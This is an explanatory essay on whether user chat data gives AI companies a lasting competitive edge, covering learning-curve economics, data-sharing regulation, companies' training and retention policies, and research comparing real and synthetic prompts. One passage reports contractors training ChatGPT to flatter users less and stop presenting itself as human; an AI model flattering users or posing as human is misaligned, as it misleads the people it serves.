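A firm can lose its lead even when rivals can't get its data, if they can copy what it learned from that data. Rivals can see and imitate a new software feature, but not how a company uses customer feedback to decide which call-centre worker takes which call. AI models fall somewhere in between, since anyone can query a model but nobody outside the company can inspect its training.

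Finally, customer data protects a firm only if the resulting improvements reach users before the data becomes outdated. Many online services improve while people are using them, but a chatbot usually learns across users only when its maker trains and releases a new version. A conversation today may therefore not improve the chatbot for other users for months. That delay is harmless if people's requests stay much the same, but requests in Microsoft's Copilot log changed markedly within half a year.

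The guide leaves out the possibility that a better product attracts better data. *Competing Bandits* (2020) studies firms that choose how their algorithms learn while competing for the same users. It finds that a better learning algorithm also gathers higher-quality data, so counting records understates the leader's advantage. Something similar could easily happen with coding agents. People give day-long jobs to an agent that has some chance of finishing them, and its maker learns where such jobs go wrong. The maker of a weaker agent mostly sees short jobs, however many users it has.

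### An invented learning curve

The condition about the learning curve is the hardest to judge for AI, and a made-up example helps to show why. Suppose that a model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 100, is

100 × N / (N + K)

where N is the number of user sessions the company has learned from and K measures how hard the tasks are to learn, both in millions. When N equals K, quality is 50. One company always has ten times as many sessions as the other.

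| Difficulty K | Leader's sessions | Follower's sessions | Leader's quality | Follower's quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 14.7 |
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 99.8 | 98.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 500 | 50 | 83.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 4.3 |

In the first row the leader is clearly better. When both companies grow tenfold, the gap in quality nearly closes, even though the leader's lead in sessions grows from 45 million to 450 million. If people then start asking for much harder work, so that K rises to 100, the gap widens to 50 points. When K is 10,000, the work is so hard that neither company has learned much, and the gap shrinks again.

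The score on this curve depends only on the ratio of sessions to difficulty, K. If K had grown tenfold along with the companies, the scores would have stayed at 98.0 and 83.3. A data lead therefore lasts only while new tasks give models more to learn at about the pace that usage grows. Sceptics assume a fixed set of tasks, on which models soon learn all they can from users' data. Believers in the flywheel can reply that people now ask AI for work they wouldn't have tried two years ago. Researchers have measured curves of this kind for search engines, but a search engine does much the same job every year.

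The gap in quality may also be a poor measure of what customers would pay for. In the second row, the leader gets about one session in 500 wrong and the follower about one in 51, so the follower fails almost ten times as often. If the scores were the chance of getting each step of a job right, and one mistake ruined the job, the leader would finish a 50-step job 90% of the time and the follower 37%. Hagiu and Wright make a similar point about driver-assistance systems such as Mobileye's. A moderate amount of driving data might bring 90% accuracy, but most of the value lies in getting from there to 99.99%, which takes far more data. The closing gap is the better guide for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but failure rates are the better guide for an agent that works unsupervised, at least until it learns to catch its own mistakes.

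Learning curves may also start flat, because a firm needs some minimum amount of data before it learns anything useful. Hagiu and Wright used such a curve to study what happens when learning becomes easier for both firms, for instance because someone publishes a dataset. If both firms are already on the rising part, the follower benefits more, because the leader's advantage ends sooner. If both are still on the flat part, the leader benefits more, because it reaches the rising part sooner. Public datasets of user conversations therefore help a small company catch up on tasks that models are already learning from users, but might widen the gap on work that no model can yet do.

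### Forced sharing and pooling

If exclusive data protects a leading firm, one remedy is to make that firm share it. In *Why Data Should Be Shared*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Mayer-Schönberger (2025) argues that governments should mandate access to data instead of breaking up large platforms, which he says treats a symptom. Firms have little reason to share voluntarily. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) explains that giving data to a competitor directly improves the competitor's model, and the giver can lose customers as a result.

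Some economic theory supports Mayer-Schönberger's view. Prüfer and Schottmüller modelled two firms that repeatedly choose how much to spend on innovation, where having more users makes innovation cheaper. Such a market tips towards monopoly under very mild conditions. Once it has tipped, neither firm has much reason to innovate, and the firms can prevent this by sharing their user information. Hagiu and Wright's model also ends with one winner, but they are less worried because the entrant can compete on price.

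Price competition is also why data sharing can backfire in their model. An entrant that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to sell at a loss to gather its own.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the incumbent's data adds $10 a month to the value each customer gets, and that the entrant could collect the same data by serving everyone for one month. Without data, the entrant's product is worth $5 a month more than the incumbent's. The firms and the customers all value a dollar next month at 90 cents today. Without a data-sharing rule, the entrant sells at $5 below cost for a month, takes every customer, and charges $5 above cost from then on. Customers are $10 a month better off than if they bought the incumbent's product at cost and without data, a gain worth $100 in today's money.

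Now suppose a regulator will give the entrant the data after one month. The entrant waits and charges its cost in the meantime, so the incumbent can keep the customers for that month at a price $5 above its own cost. The customers gain $5 in the first month and $10 a month afterwards, or $95 in all, which is $5 less than without the rule.

Forced sharing helps customers, however, if the entrant's product is better by only 50 cents. Without sharing, the entrant never catches up, the incumbent overcharges forever, and customers gain $50. With sharing, they gain $90.50. In this model, forced sharing hurts customers when the entrant could have won, or nearly won, without help, and helps them when the entrant had no real chance. It never reduces total value, which includes the firms' profits as well as the customers' gains.

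How far this applies to AI depends on why companies offer chatbots so cheaply. If they do it to collect data, a data-sharing rule would weaken their reason to keep prices low. If they mainly want to turn free users into paying ones, they would keep prices low anyway, and the rule would do little harm.

Rhodes, Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Digital Ecosystems and Data Regulation*, studied a large firm with many products that competes against a specialist in each market. This is closer to the case Radsch worries about, and the paper also discusses Google as an example. If the large firm has to share its data for free, the specialists do better and invest more. But the large firm has less reason to gather data, so it invests less and may raise its prices. Sharing benefits customers only if the specialists are good enough at innovating. A ban on moving data between products is worse for customers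 than free sharing, because it weakens the large firm's products without improving anyone else's.

Pooling among the small firms can backfire too. When the specialists in this model form a data cooperative, the large firm cuts its prices to draw customers, and therefore data, away from it, which can leave the members worse off. Payment helps in both cases. Rhodes and colleagues show that the large firm has a reason to keep gathering data if specialists pay it for access, and that at the right price customers do better than with no rule. They also mention a simpler model by Kraemer and Shekhar, in which a firm has a monopoly in one market and a single rival in another, and forced sharing always benefits customers. Theory therefore can't settle whether a particular sharing order, such as the ones regulators have begun to impose on search, will help.

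Hagiu and Wright conclude that privacy rules can similarly entrench the leader, even when they apply equally to every firm. If customers can easily keep their data to themselves, every firm learns more slowly, which hurts a firm that still has a lot to learn more than one that has finished. Ribera Martínez (2026), in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, objects to the bans on combining data, which regulators designed for older platforms, arguing that language models can't work without combining data. Ribera Martínez proposes letting companies combine it if they use privacy-preserving techniques that meet a measurable standard.

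### The theory applied to AI companies

Hagiu and Wright (2025) address AI directly in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy*. According to a briefing by Oxera (2025), an economics consultancy of which Wright is an associate, they see little data feedback in building large general models, because developers train these mostly on public data and get only limited feedback from their use. User data matters more when developers adapt models to particular purposes, but no firm has exclusive control of a whole category of it. Customers can choose among many AI products, and some, such as the search assistant Perplexity, run on models from several companies.

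Drawing on this paper and three others, Oxera rates data feedback as low for building general models and medium for adapting them and running services on them. It thinks tipping is more likely in computing power and in some services run by large firms that already have a route to users.

The low rating for general models is now the most doubtful part of this assessment. The paper appeared in January 2025, when reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was just taking off and almost a year before Claude Code's commercial breakthrough. A company that trains its main model on failures from its own coding agent gets much more feedback from use than Hagiu and Wright assumed. Oxera's briefing isn't entirely consistent on this point, since it also describes a cycle in which better models bring in more usage data and make concentration more likely.

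AI could become concentrated even if that cycle is weak. Korinek and Vipra (2025) find large economies of scale and scope in building AI models, which might eventually push the industry towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. So far that hasn't happened, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that competition in these models has been lively over the past three years. But if only two or three developers remain in a few years, the cost of computing could explain it just as well as user data.

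## How much user data companies may train on

A company's logs can give it a training advantage only if it may train on them. AI companies generally reserve the right to train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user objects, and promise not to train on conversations from business accounts unless the customer agrees. So the company may train on the shop owner's conversation if she signed up on her own, but not by default if she used an employer's business account.

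### Personal accounts

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy rules of six American developers, which by some estimates have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They collected 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, by following links from each company's main privacy policy and opening a new account with each chatbot to find the documents that users see at sign-up and in the settings. OpenAI relied on at least six. The researchers labelled the relevant passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second researcher checked each person's labels.

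King and colleagues found that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The companies mostly write that they "may" use chats, which the researchers take to mean that they do. Amazon's written policies don't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. The study therefore shows what the companies allow themselves to do, but not how much of the permitted data they actually train on.

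The table combines these findings with newer rules from OpenAI and Anthropic. The other four rows describe the position in 2025.

| Company and chatbot | Trains on personal chats by default | Opt-out | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | No fixed limit; within 30 days of deletion, with exceptions |
| Anthropic, Claude | Yes, since autumn 2025 | Yes | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
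| Google, Gemini | Yes | Yes, but no clear route | 18 months by default; three years for chats that reviewers read |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Yes | Yes | Limited period |
| Meta, Meta AI | Yes | None clearly described | No fixed limit |
| Amazon, Nova | Apparently, from a notice in the chatbot | None described | No fixed limit |

All six also seem to keep some chats indefinitely for safety investigations or quality checks. Google, Meta and Microsoft may add data from their other products, which supports Radsch's point about firms with many products. Teenagers' chats are a smaller source. Microsoft doesn't train on chats from logged-in users under 18, Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they agree, and Anthropic doesn't accept users under 18.

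Opting out of training doesn't exclude all of a user's data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out covers only new conversations. If a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. The same rules apply to its coding agent, Codex, when people use it through a personal account. Codex also has a separate setting for training on "full environments", which isn't affected by turning off training in ChatGPT. Users can keep a single conversation out of training by using a temporary chat.

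OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it must keep them for legal or security reasons, or has already de-identified them by stripping out identifying details and cutting the link to the account. A de-identified chat that is already in a training set can stay there after the user deletes it.

Until September 2025, Anthropic was the exception among the six because it trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October to keep using Claude. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), a note for a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, described it more bluntly as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The new default applies to the free plan and the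 paid Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code when people use it through those plans.

Anthropic also extended the time it keeps data from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. With a 30-day limit, most of a year's conversations would be deleted before the next training run began, whereas a five-year limit lets Anthropic train a model in 2029 on a coding session from 2025. Anthropic may use some data even when a user opts out. Its *Is my data used for model training?* lists conversations flagged for safety review, which Anthropic may use to train models that detect misuse, and conversations on which the user clicked a feedback button. Anthropic doesn't collect raw content from connected services such as Google Drive for training, but anything a user copies into the chat counts as part of the conversation.

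The flywheel account of Claude Code fits poorly with the dates. Claude Code's breakthrough came in December 2025, only about two months after the new terms took full effect, so sessions collected by default from personal accounts can have contributed very little to the models it ran on then. Anthropic did already have some data from users who had opted in. Still, the company presumably expected the new data to be worth losing some goodwill, and it told users that their data would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning.

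### What happens to a chat inside a company

Some AI companies have people review users' chats to help improve their models. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a September article on the technology site 404 Media, describes leaked OpenAI documents and real user prompts. OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and criticize the chatbot's replies. The documents show them teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they see a prompt, but it admitted to Cox that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

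OpenAI's help pages disclose the practice in general terms, mention that outside firms do "data annotation", and tell users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anybody to review. King and colleagues found similar warnings at Google. They also cite journalists who spoke to contractors reviewing chats for Meta. The contractors routinely saw identifying information, and the journalists identified at least one user from the material.

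Project Lily is evidence that OpenAI mainly wants the prompts from its users' conversations. Users provide the prompts, and paid reviewers judge the answers. If users' reactions were enough to show which answers were good, OpenAI would have much less reason to pay hundreds of reviewers. Reviewers can also notice faults that users may like, such as flattery. A rival can hire reviewers too, so OpenAI's advantage here is mainly its supply of real, recent prompts.

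The reviewers can read only a tiny share of these conversations. If 500 reviewers each read 200 a day, they would read 100,000 in total. ChatGPT probably handles around a billion conversations a day, if they are about as long as those in WildChat, so the reviewers would see one in ten thousand. OpenAI must use automated methods for the rest or leave most of the data unused.

### Business accounts

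The promises not to train on business customers' data cover most of the organizations whose work DePue would most like models to learn from. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* excludes from training the data from its business, education and healthcare products and from its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. Anthropic's consumer terms don't apply to Claude for Work, its government and education products, or its API, including API use through Amazon's and Google's clouds. If a hospital, bank or law firm buys either company's business product, its data isn't used for training unless it opts in.

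OpenAI gives eligible API customers free daily use if they share their traffic, according to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Larger customers can get up to a million tokens a day on the bigger models and ten million on the smaller ones, and newer or smaller customers can get a quarter of that. Customers can also share the tests they use to check a model's work, in return for up to seven free test runs a week. Such a test may be more useful for training than many ordinary conversations, because it pairs a real business task with a way to score the result, and reinforcement learning needs both. Enterprise customers can't opt in to sharing their traffic, so the offer mainly attracts smaller firms and independent developers.

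Professional work also reaches the training pool through personal accounts. Freelancers and small business owners often have only personal accounts, and employees may use their own accounts at work. The business promises cover only customers who have signed a business agreement, so they don't protect a lawyer who pastes a contract into a personal ChatGPT account.

How much data the promises protect is disputed. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, warn that AI companies could learn enough from business customers to compete with them, though they say it is unclear whether any company does so. OpenAI promises not to use "Customer Content" to "develop or improve the Services", and Anthropic's terms forbid it to train models on such content. Both define the content roughly as the customer's inputs and the outputs they receive.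 Dinneen and Vagle argue that this leaves out patterns of behaviour, usage records, and summaries that a company might create from conversations without showing them to the customer. The wording might also not cover other uses, such as building tests or training a separate model to detect misuse.

Customers would also struggle to detect a breach, since only the AI company knows what went into a training run. Dinneen and Vagle add that providers usually keep the right to change their terms, and recommend contracts that list what a provider may do with the data and forbid everything else. The main safeguard against covert training is currently the harm to a company's reputation if it were discovered.

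The companies' accounts are least clear about metadata, meaning records of use rather than the text itself. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that Anthropic doesn't train on the metadata it collects from businesses, and that OpenAI uses it only to understand how people use its services. But according to Li (2026), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company uses some metadata to improve its models. Li's article, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, summarizes a report by The Information. Metadata might show which kinds of task users abandon, but it can't teach a model a subject such as accounting.

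OpenAI's statements about one case show how hard it is to trace data after de-identification. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster asked whether private material from Codex had played a role. OpenAI replied that nobody had accessed the two men's data for the proof, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

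The next day, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Smithsonian magazine that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system. This is compatible with its earlier statement, because it covers only Buckmaster and only those two months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that the two approaches looked different, so there is little sign that the data helped. But OpenAI couldn't rule out that it did, despite having a strong incentive to do so.

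### Businesses that hold data back

Some companies don't rely on the promises and keep their most sensitive work away from outside models. Their distrust grew in June 2026, when Anthropic began keeping prompts to its strongest models, and the answers, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explained that this was for safety work, and the rule applied on every platform that offered the models. Customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which Anthropic stores nothing, couldn't use these models. The rule didn't permit training on the data, but customers had to trust Anthropic with a copy.

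Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) and Li describe the reactions:

- Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, stopped offering Anthropic's Fable model through its platform and demanded a guarantee of zero retention that Anthropic could not later withdraw.
- Nvidia, the chip maker, used Fable for less sensitive work such as open-source software, and its own Nemotron models for tasks such as monitoring its supply chain.
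- Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works for the US government, barred staff from using Fable for its proprietary cybersecurity work.
- A large American utility dropped plans to test Fable on critical parts of the power grid, but still used Anthropic's products in finance and personnel.
- Novo Nordisk, the drug maker, let staff use Claude with public and general material but not with proprietary data.

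Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement within months. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published on 1 September, announced a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic restored zero retention for eligible customers until the system was ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* notes that OpenAI had announced its own method of safety monitoring without retention a month earlier. By late November, business customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

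So large customers can still make AI companies change their terms, at least while those customers can choose between suppliers. This counts against Dinneen and Vagle's fear that a dominant company could demand the data as a condition of access, although they describe that as a risk for a future with fewer competitors. It also supports the reader who told DePue that businesses with valuable know-how would refuse to let AI companies store it.

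Most of these companies are large, and several work in defence, energy or other sensitive fields. A typical company probably worries less and negotiates less. But some of the companies that hold back have knowledge that models are most likely to lack. AI companies also lose more when a company holds back than when its contract bans training. When Novo Nordisk's chemists don't type their problem into Claude, Anthropic doesn't learn even in general terms what they needed help with.

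### European law

US privacy law does little to stop companies from training on their users' chats. California's law, which King and colleagues call the country's most comprehensive, gives people rights over their data but doesn't forbid companies from collecting it. Federal regulators have made three companies delete personal data and the algorithms built from it, but by 2025 they had not done this to a large developer of language models.

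The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires a company to have a legal basis for any use of personal data. King and colleagues list the usual ones as consent, a contract, or the company's "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest suits AI companies best because it doesn't require them to ask each user first. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in a December 2024 opinion that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model. The company must show that it needs the personal data for its purpose and that users' rights don't outweigh its interest.

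People can object to processing on this basis, which is one reason companies need a working opt-out in Europe. In 2023, Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month, and lifted the block after OpenAI made changes that included giving Europeans a way to object to training. The regulation also limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose, and sets stricter conditions for sensitive information such as health records. These stricter conditions are a problem for chatbots because people mention their illnesses in requests about something else.

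Under European data-protection law, an AI company usually acts as a "processor" for its business customers, handling personal data on their behalf and under their instructions. It can't simply decide to train on that data for its own purposes, so the exclusion of business data from training has some legal force beyond the contract. But the law covers only personal data. Information about a customer's manufacturing process or pricing method may include none, in which case only the contract and trade-secret law protect it.

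European law therefore reduces and filters the data that companies get from personal accounts but doesn't cut it off. It also makes the logs slightly less exclusive, because users have a right to a copy of the data they provided in a form they can pass to another company. A rival would have to persuade millions of people to use that right, though. Business logs are even less exclusive, because the customer has its own records of the work and can sell them to any developer.

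### How much text this is

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, provides the best public figure for message volume. By July 2025, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week through ChatGPT's consumer plans, or about 2.6 billion a day and 936 billion a year. The two public conversation sets give a range for the lengths of messages and answers.

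| | Lengths as in LMSYS-Chat-1M | Lengths as in WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per user message | 70 | 296 |
| Users' text per year | 66 trillion | 277 trillion |
| Tokens per answer | 215 | 441 |
| Model's text per year | 201 trillion | 413 trillion |

For comparison, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people, after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. DePue also gives the 300 trillion figure. At the longer message length, ChatGPT's users send nearly that much text in a year. ChatGPT now has more than 900 million users, so at the same rate per person, the estimates of user text would be almost 30% higher today.

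This comparison overstates how much useful text the chat logs contain. Epoch AI's estimate is adjusted for poor and repeated text, and the chat figures aren't. Users also paste in articles, emails and code, some of it already on the web, and sometimes paste the same file again with the next question. In WildChat, the standard deviation of message length is more than five times the average, so a small number of very long messages make up much of the total. The lower estimate is probably closer to what people write themselves, and may still be too high.

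Opt-outs and filters then remove some of the remaining text, but companies don't say how much. If a quarter of it comes from people who have opted out, and filters discard two thirds of the rest as trivial or repeated, between 16 and 69 trillion tokens a year would remain, or about three to twelve times the text in Olmo 3's pretraining run. A company with a tenth of ChatGPT's users would have between 1.6 and 7 trillion tokens a year.

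Even the smaller company would have plenty of data for post-training. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used as many prompts as ChatGPT receives in less than four seconds, and a service with one hundredth of the traffic would receive that many in about six minutes. Quantity alone therefore can't separate a leader from a follower at this stage, although a larger pool contains more rare cases to choose from.

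Most of the text also contains nothing scarce. The model wrote more than half of it, and the users' part is largely everyday conversation. Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70% of consumer messages were unrelated to work and only 4.2% concerned programming. Many programmers use Codex or the API instead, so the 4.2% figure understates programming's share of OpenAI's total traffic, but API data is off limits for training by default.

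Even if only a quarter of messages concern work, ChatGPT receives about 650 million work messages a day from personal accounts, and over 100 million about programming. Some come from people with professional problems that no public text describes. Filters have to find these among messages about recipes and homework, usually without information about who sent them or whether the answer worked.

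## What real prompts add to training

OpenAI pays reviewers to judge answers to its users' prompts, which suggests that it values the prompts even without the users' reactions. Real prompts add less to training if a developer could have guessed them, downloaded similar ones or had a model write them. Researchers have compared real prompts with all three alternatives.

### InstructGPT and the academic exercises

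OpenAI made the first well-known comparison before ChatGPT existed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed requests. Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models and regularly saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The team left out traffic from customers' own software, stripped personal information, took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and removed near-duplicates by checking for prompts that shared a long opening.

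OpenAI could not begin training InstructGPT on real prompts, because people seldom gave instructions to a model that couldn't follow them. Contractors wrote the first batch, partly from the plans that customers had described when they joined the waiting list. Real requests came only after a model could follow instructions.

For comparison, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which researchers had made by rewriting standard language-processing exercises as instructions. Contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%.

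That comparison favored InstructGPT, which had also learned from contractors' rankings of answers. A fairer comparison uses an intermediate model that OpenAI had fine-tuned only on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. FLAN's answers beat that model's 29.8% of the time and T0's did so 26.8% of the time, so 13,000 suitable examples improved answers more than a million unsuitable ones did.

Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also thought academic datasets could hardly match the variety of what real people type.

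Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. Contractors had written InstructGPT's example answers to be helpful, while the public exercises used the answers already in their datasets. The test prompts also came from the same service as the training prompts, which favours a model trained on that mix. InstructGPT got worse at some of the academic tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, until the team mixed ordinary pretraining text back in.

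InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, though its training data contained very little of either. It seems to have learned to do what it was asked and to have applied this to abilities GPT-3 already had.

The comparison is partly out of date. In 2022 the public alternative to OpenAI's prompts was a collection of exercises, but now it is WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations with ChatGPT.

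### Unequal access to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, is a good place to study prompts separately from reactions. A developer that serves its own model to the site receives every prompt sent to that model. Votes are harder to get, because the developer has to request them and may receive only a fifth of the records of its own models' contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated how unevenly the site shared these prompts. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete there. They counted the contests that each of 243 models took part in, using snapshots of the public leaderboard from January 2024 to April 2025. By their estimate, OpenAI received about 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models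 shared 8.9%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, or 68 times the share of the leading academic and non-profit labs.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" collected about 5,900 contests between January and March 2025 from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from anonymous models, and identified the models by asking each one who had made it. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of the sampled contests, while no Allen Institute model appeared in more than 3.4%. Some companies also ran many unreleased versions at once, each of which collected prompts. Meta had 27 on the main site before it released Llama 4. When Cohere tried this, going from one version to three raised its share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%.

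LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that open models had 40.9% of the contests, not the 8.8% it took the critics to be claiming. The critics' own figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether the imbalance is unfair.

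Singh and colleagues then tested how useful the data was for training. They fine-tuned a small Cohere model three times, with the same amount of training but different shares of examples from the Arena. The rest came from Cohere's usual mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from the site's users, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

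| Arena examples in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, giving the paper its headline figure of a 112% gain. Each run used about 166,000 examples. The first 50,000 or so from the Arena added 19 points to the win rate, and the next 67,000 added 7. Even the best version only matched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary small model.

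Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had learned to suit one test. They also found that, on average, a fifth of the 197,217 prompts Cohere had received from the site were duplicates or near-duplicates of others, and that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. A developer with one month's prompts has therefore already seen some of the following month's test.

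LMArena correctly objected that the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena, because it used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had pointed out that models' ArenaHard scores correlate at 98.6% with their human rankings, but that correlation describes models in general. It could easily fail for a model trained on the kind of prompt that the test contains.

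MMLU also can't show whether the model improved more broadly, because fine-tuning on chat is unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of law or chemistry. The experiment needed a third test, with real requests from a different group of people, such as Microsoft Copilot's users. If the Arena-trained model had also won more often there, that would have shown that Arena's prompts taught it something general about serving people.

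A company with its own chatbot wants a model that suits its particular users, although that kind of fit is a problem for a leaderboard. If the Arena result carries over, the company gains a good deal from training on its users' requests, at least at first, but part of that gain is specific to those users. A rival with different customers would then lose less by not having those requests.

The quantities also suggest that the large companies wanted Arena prompts mainly for the leaderboard. By 2025 the site had collected about three million votes in total, roughly the number of messages ChatGPT's users send in two minutes. OpenAI already had plenty of prompts, but it had a reason to learn what Arena's users in particular would ask.

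### Prompts written by models

In 2024, it seemed that training might not need real prompts. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had Llama 3 write the prompts itself. A chat model sees each conversation in a fixed template, with a marker that opens the user's turn. The researchers gave Llama 3 that marker and nothing after it. Because the model continues whatever text it gets, it wrote a plausible user request, which they then gave back to it to answer. This produced about four million requests with answers in about 820 hours on a single graphics processor, without any example questions.

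Researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 8B model separately on Magpie data and on several public datasets, including WildChat. The Magpie models scored higher than the others on AlpacaEval, ArenaHard and WildBench, three tests of answers to general requests. On some tests they matched Meta's official chat version, which Meta had trained on more than ten million examples.

This is weaker evidence against real prompts than it seems, partly because the answers also differed. Llama 3 wrote Magpie's answers, while GPT-3.5 wrote most of WildChat's. The invented prompts also weren't independent of real people. Xu and colleagues suspect that a chat model implicitly retains the mix of requests it was trained on, since the method works even on models that were never trained to predict users' turns. If so, Magpie recovered some of the knowledge about requests that Meta had kept private when it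 released the model. The method needs a model with public weights, so it doesn't expose what OpenAI or Anthropic have learned in the same way.

Later work has been more favorable to real prompts. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained small models to reason at length before answering everyday requests. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward model scoring the answers, so users contributed only the prompts. They report that only about 7,500 prompts from WildChat gave better chat performance than alternatives such as UltraChat, a set of model-written conversations. They conclude that varied, difficult real requests draw out reasoning better than simpler synthetic ones. However, one of their chat tests, WildBench, consists of requests from WildChat, which gave the real prompts an advantage on that test.

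The result agrees with the Olmo 3 experiment, in which requests taken mostly from WildChat helped more than exercises written for invented personas. In both cases real prompts were better, but the margin was modest or depended on the test.

Real requests differ from invented ones in several ways. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) points to ambiguous requests and to people who switch languages midway. Real requests can also be longer and harder. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions, with the 1,024 requests in WildBench. The WildBench requests average 499 tokens, against 92 for MT-Bench, and GPT-4o mini rated them as harder, at 4.31 out of 5 against 3.85. WildBench's makers deliberately chose difficult requests, so ordinary chat logs would show a smaller difference.

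A developer can also train a model to imitate these habits. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes two models that learned to write the user's side of a conversation from 343,951 WildChat conversations, each with a short description of what the user wanted. Starting from a pretrained model worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant, presumably because assistants are trained to be clear and complete, and users often aren't. A developer without its own users could therefore generate any number of lifelike prompts, though they would still reflect the kinds of people who used WildChat.

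Researchers often use real requests as prompts even when a model writes every answer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) took 300,000 opening messages from WildChat and had an open Qwen model answer them. Researchers may use real requests only because WildChat is free and convenient.

Raw prompts need cleaning, partly because WildChat contains many near-identical automated messages. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) grouped prompts by their first 100 characters and kept at most five from each group, much as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. It also dropped very short prompts, which tend to produce generic behaviour. A log with ten times as many messages may therefore contain far fewer than ten times as many useful prompts.

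### Mixing real and synthetic data

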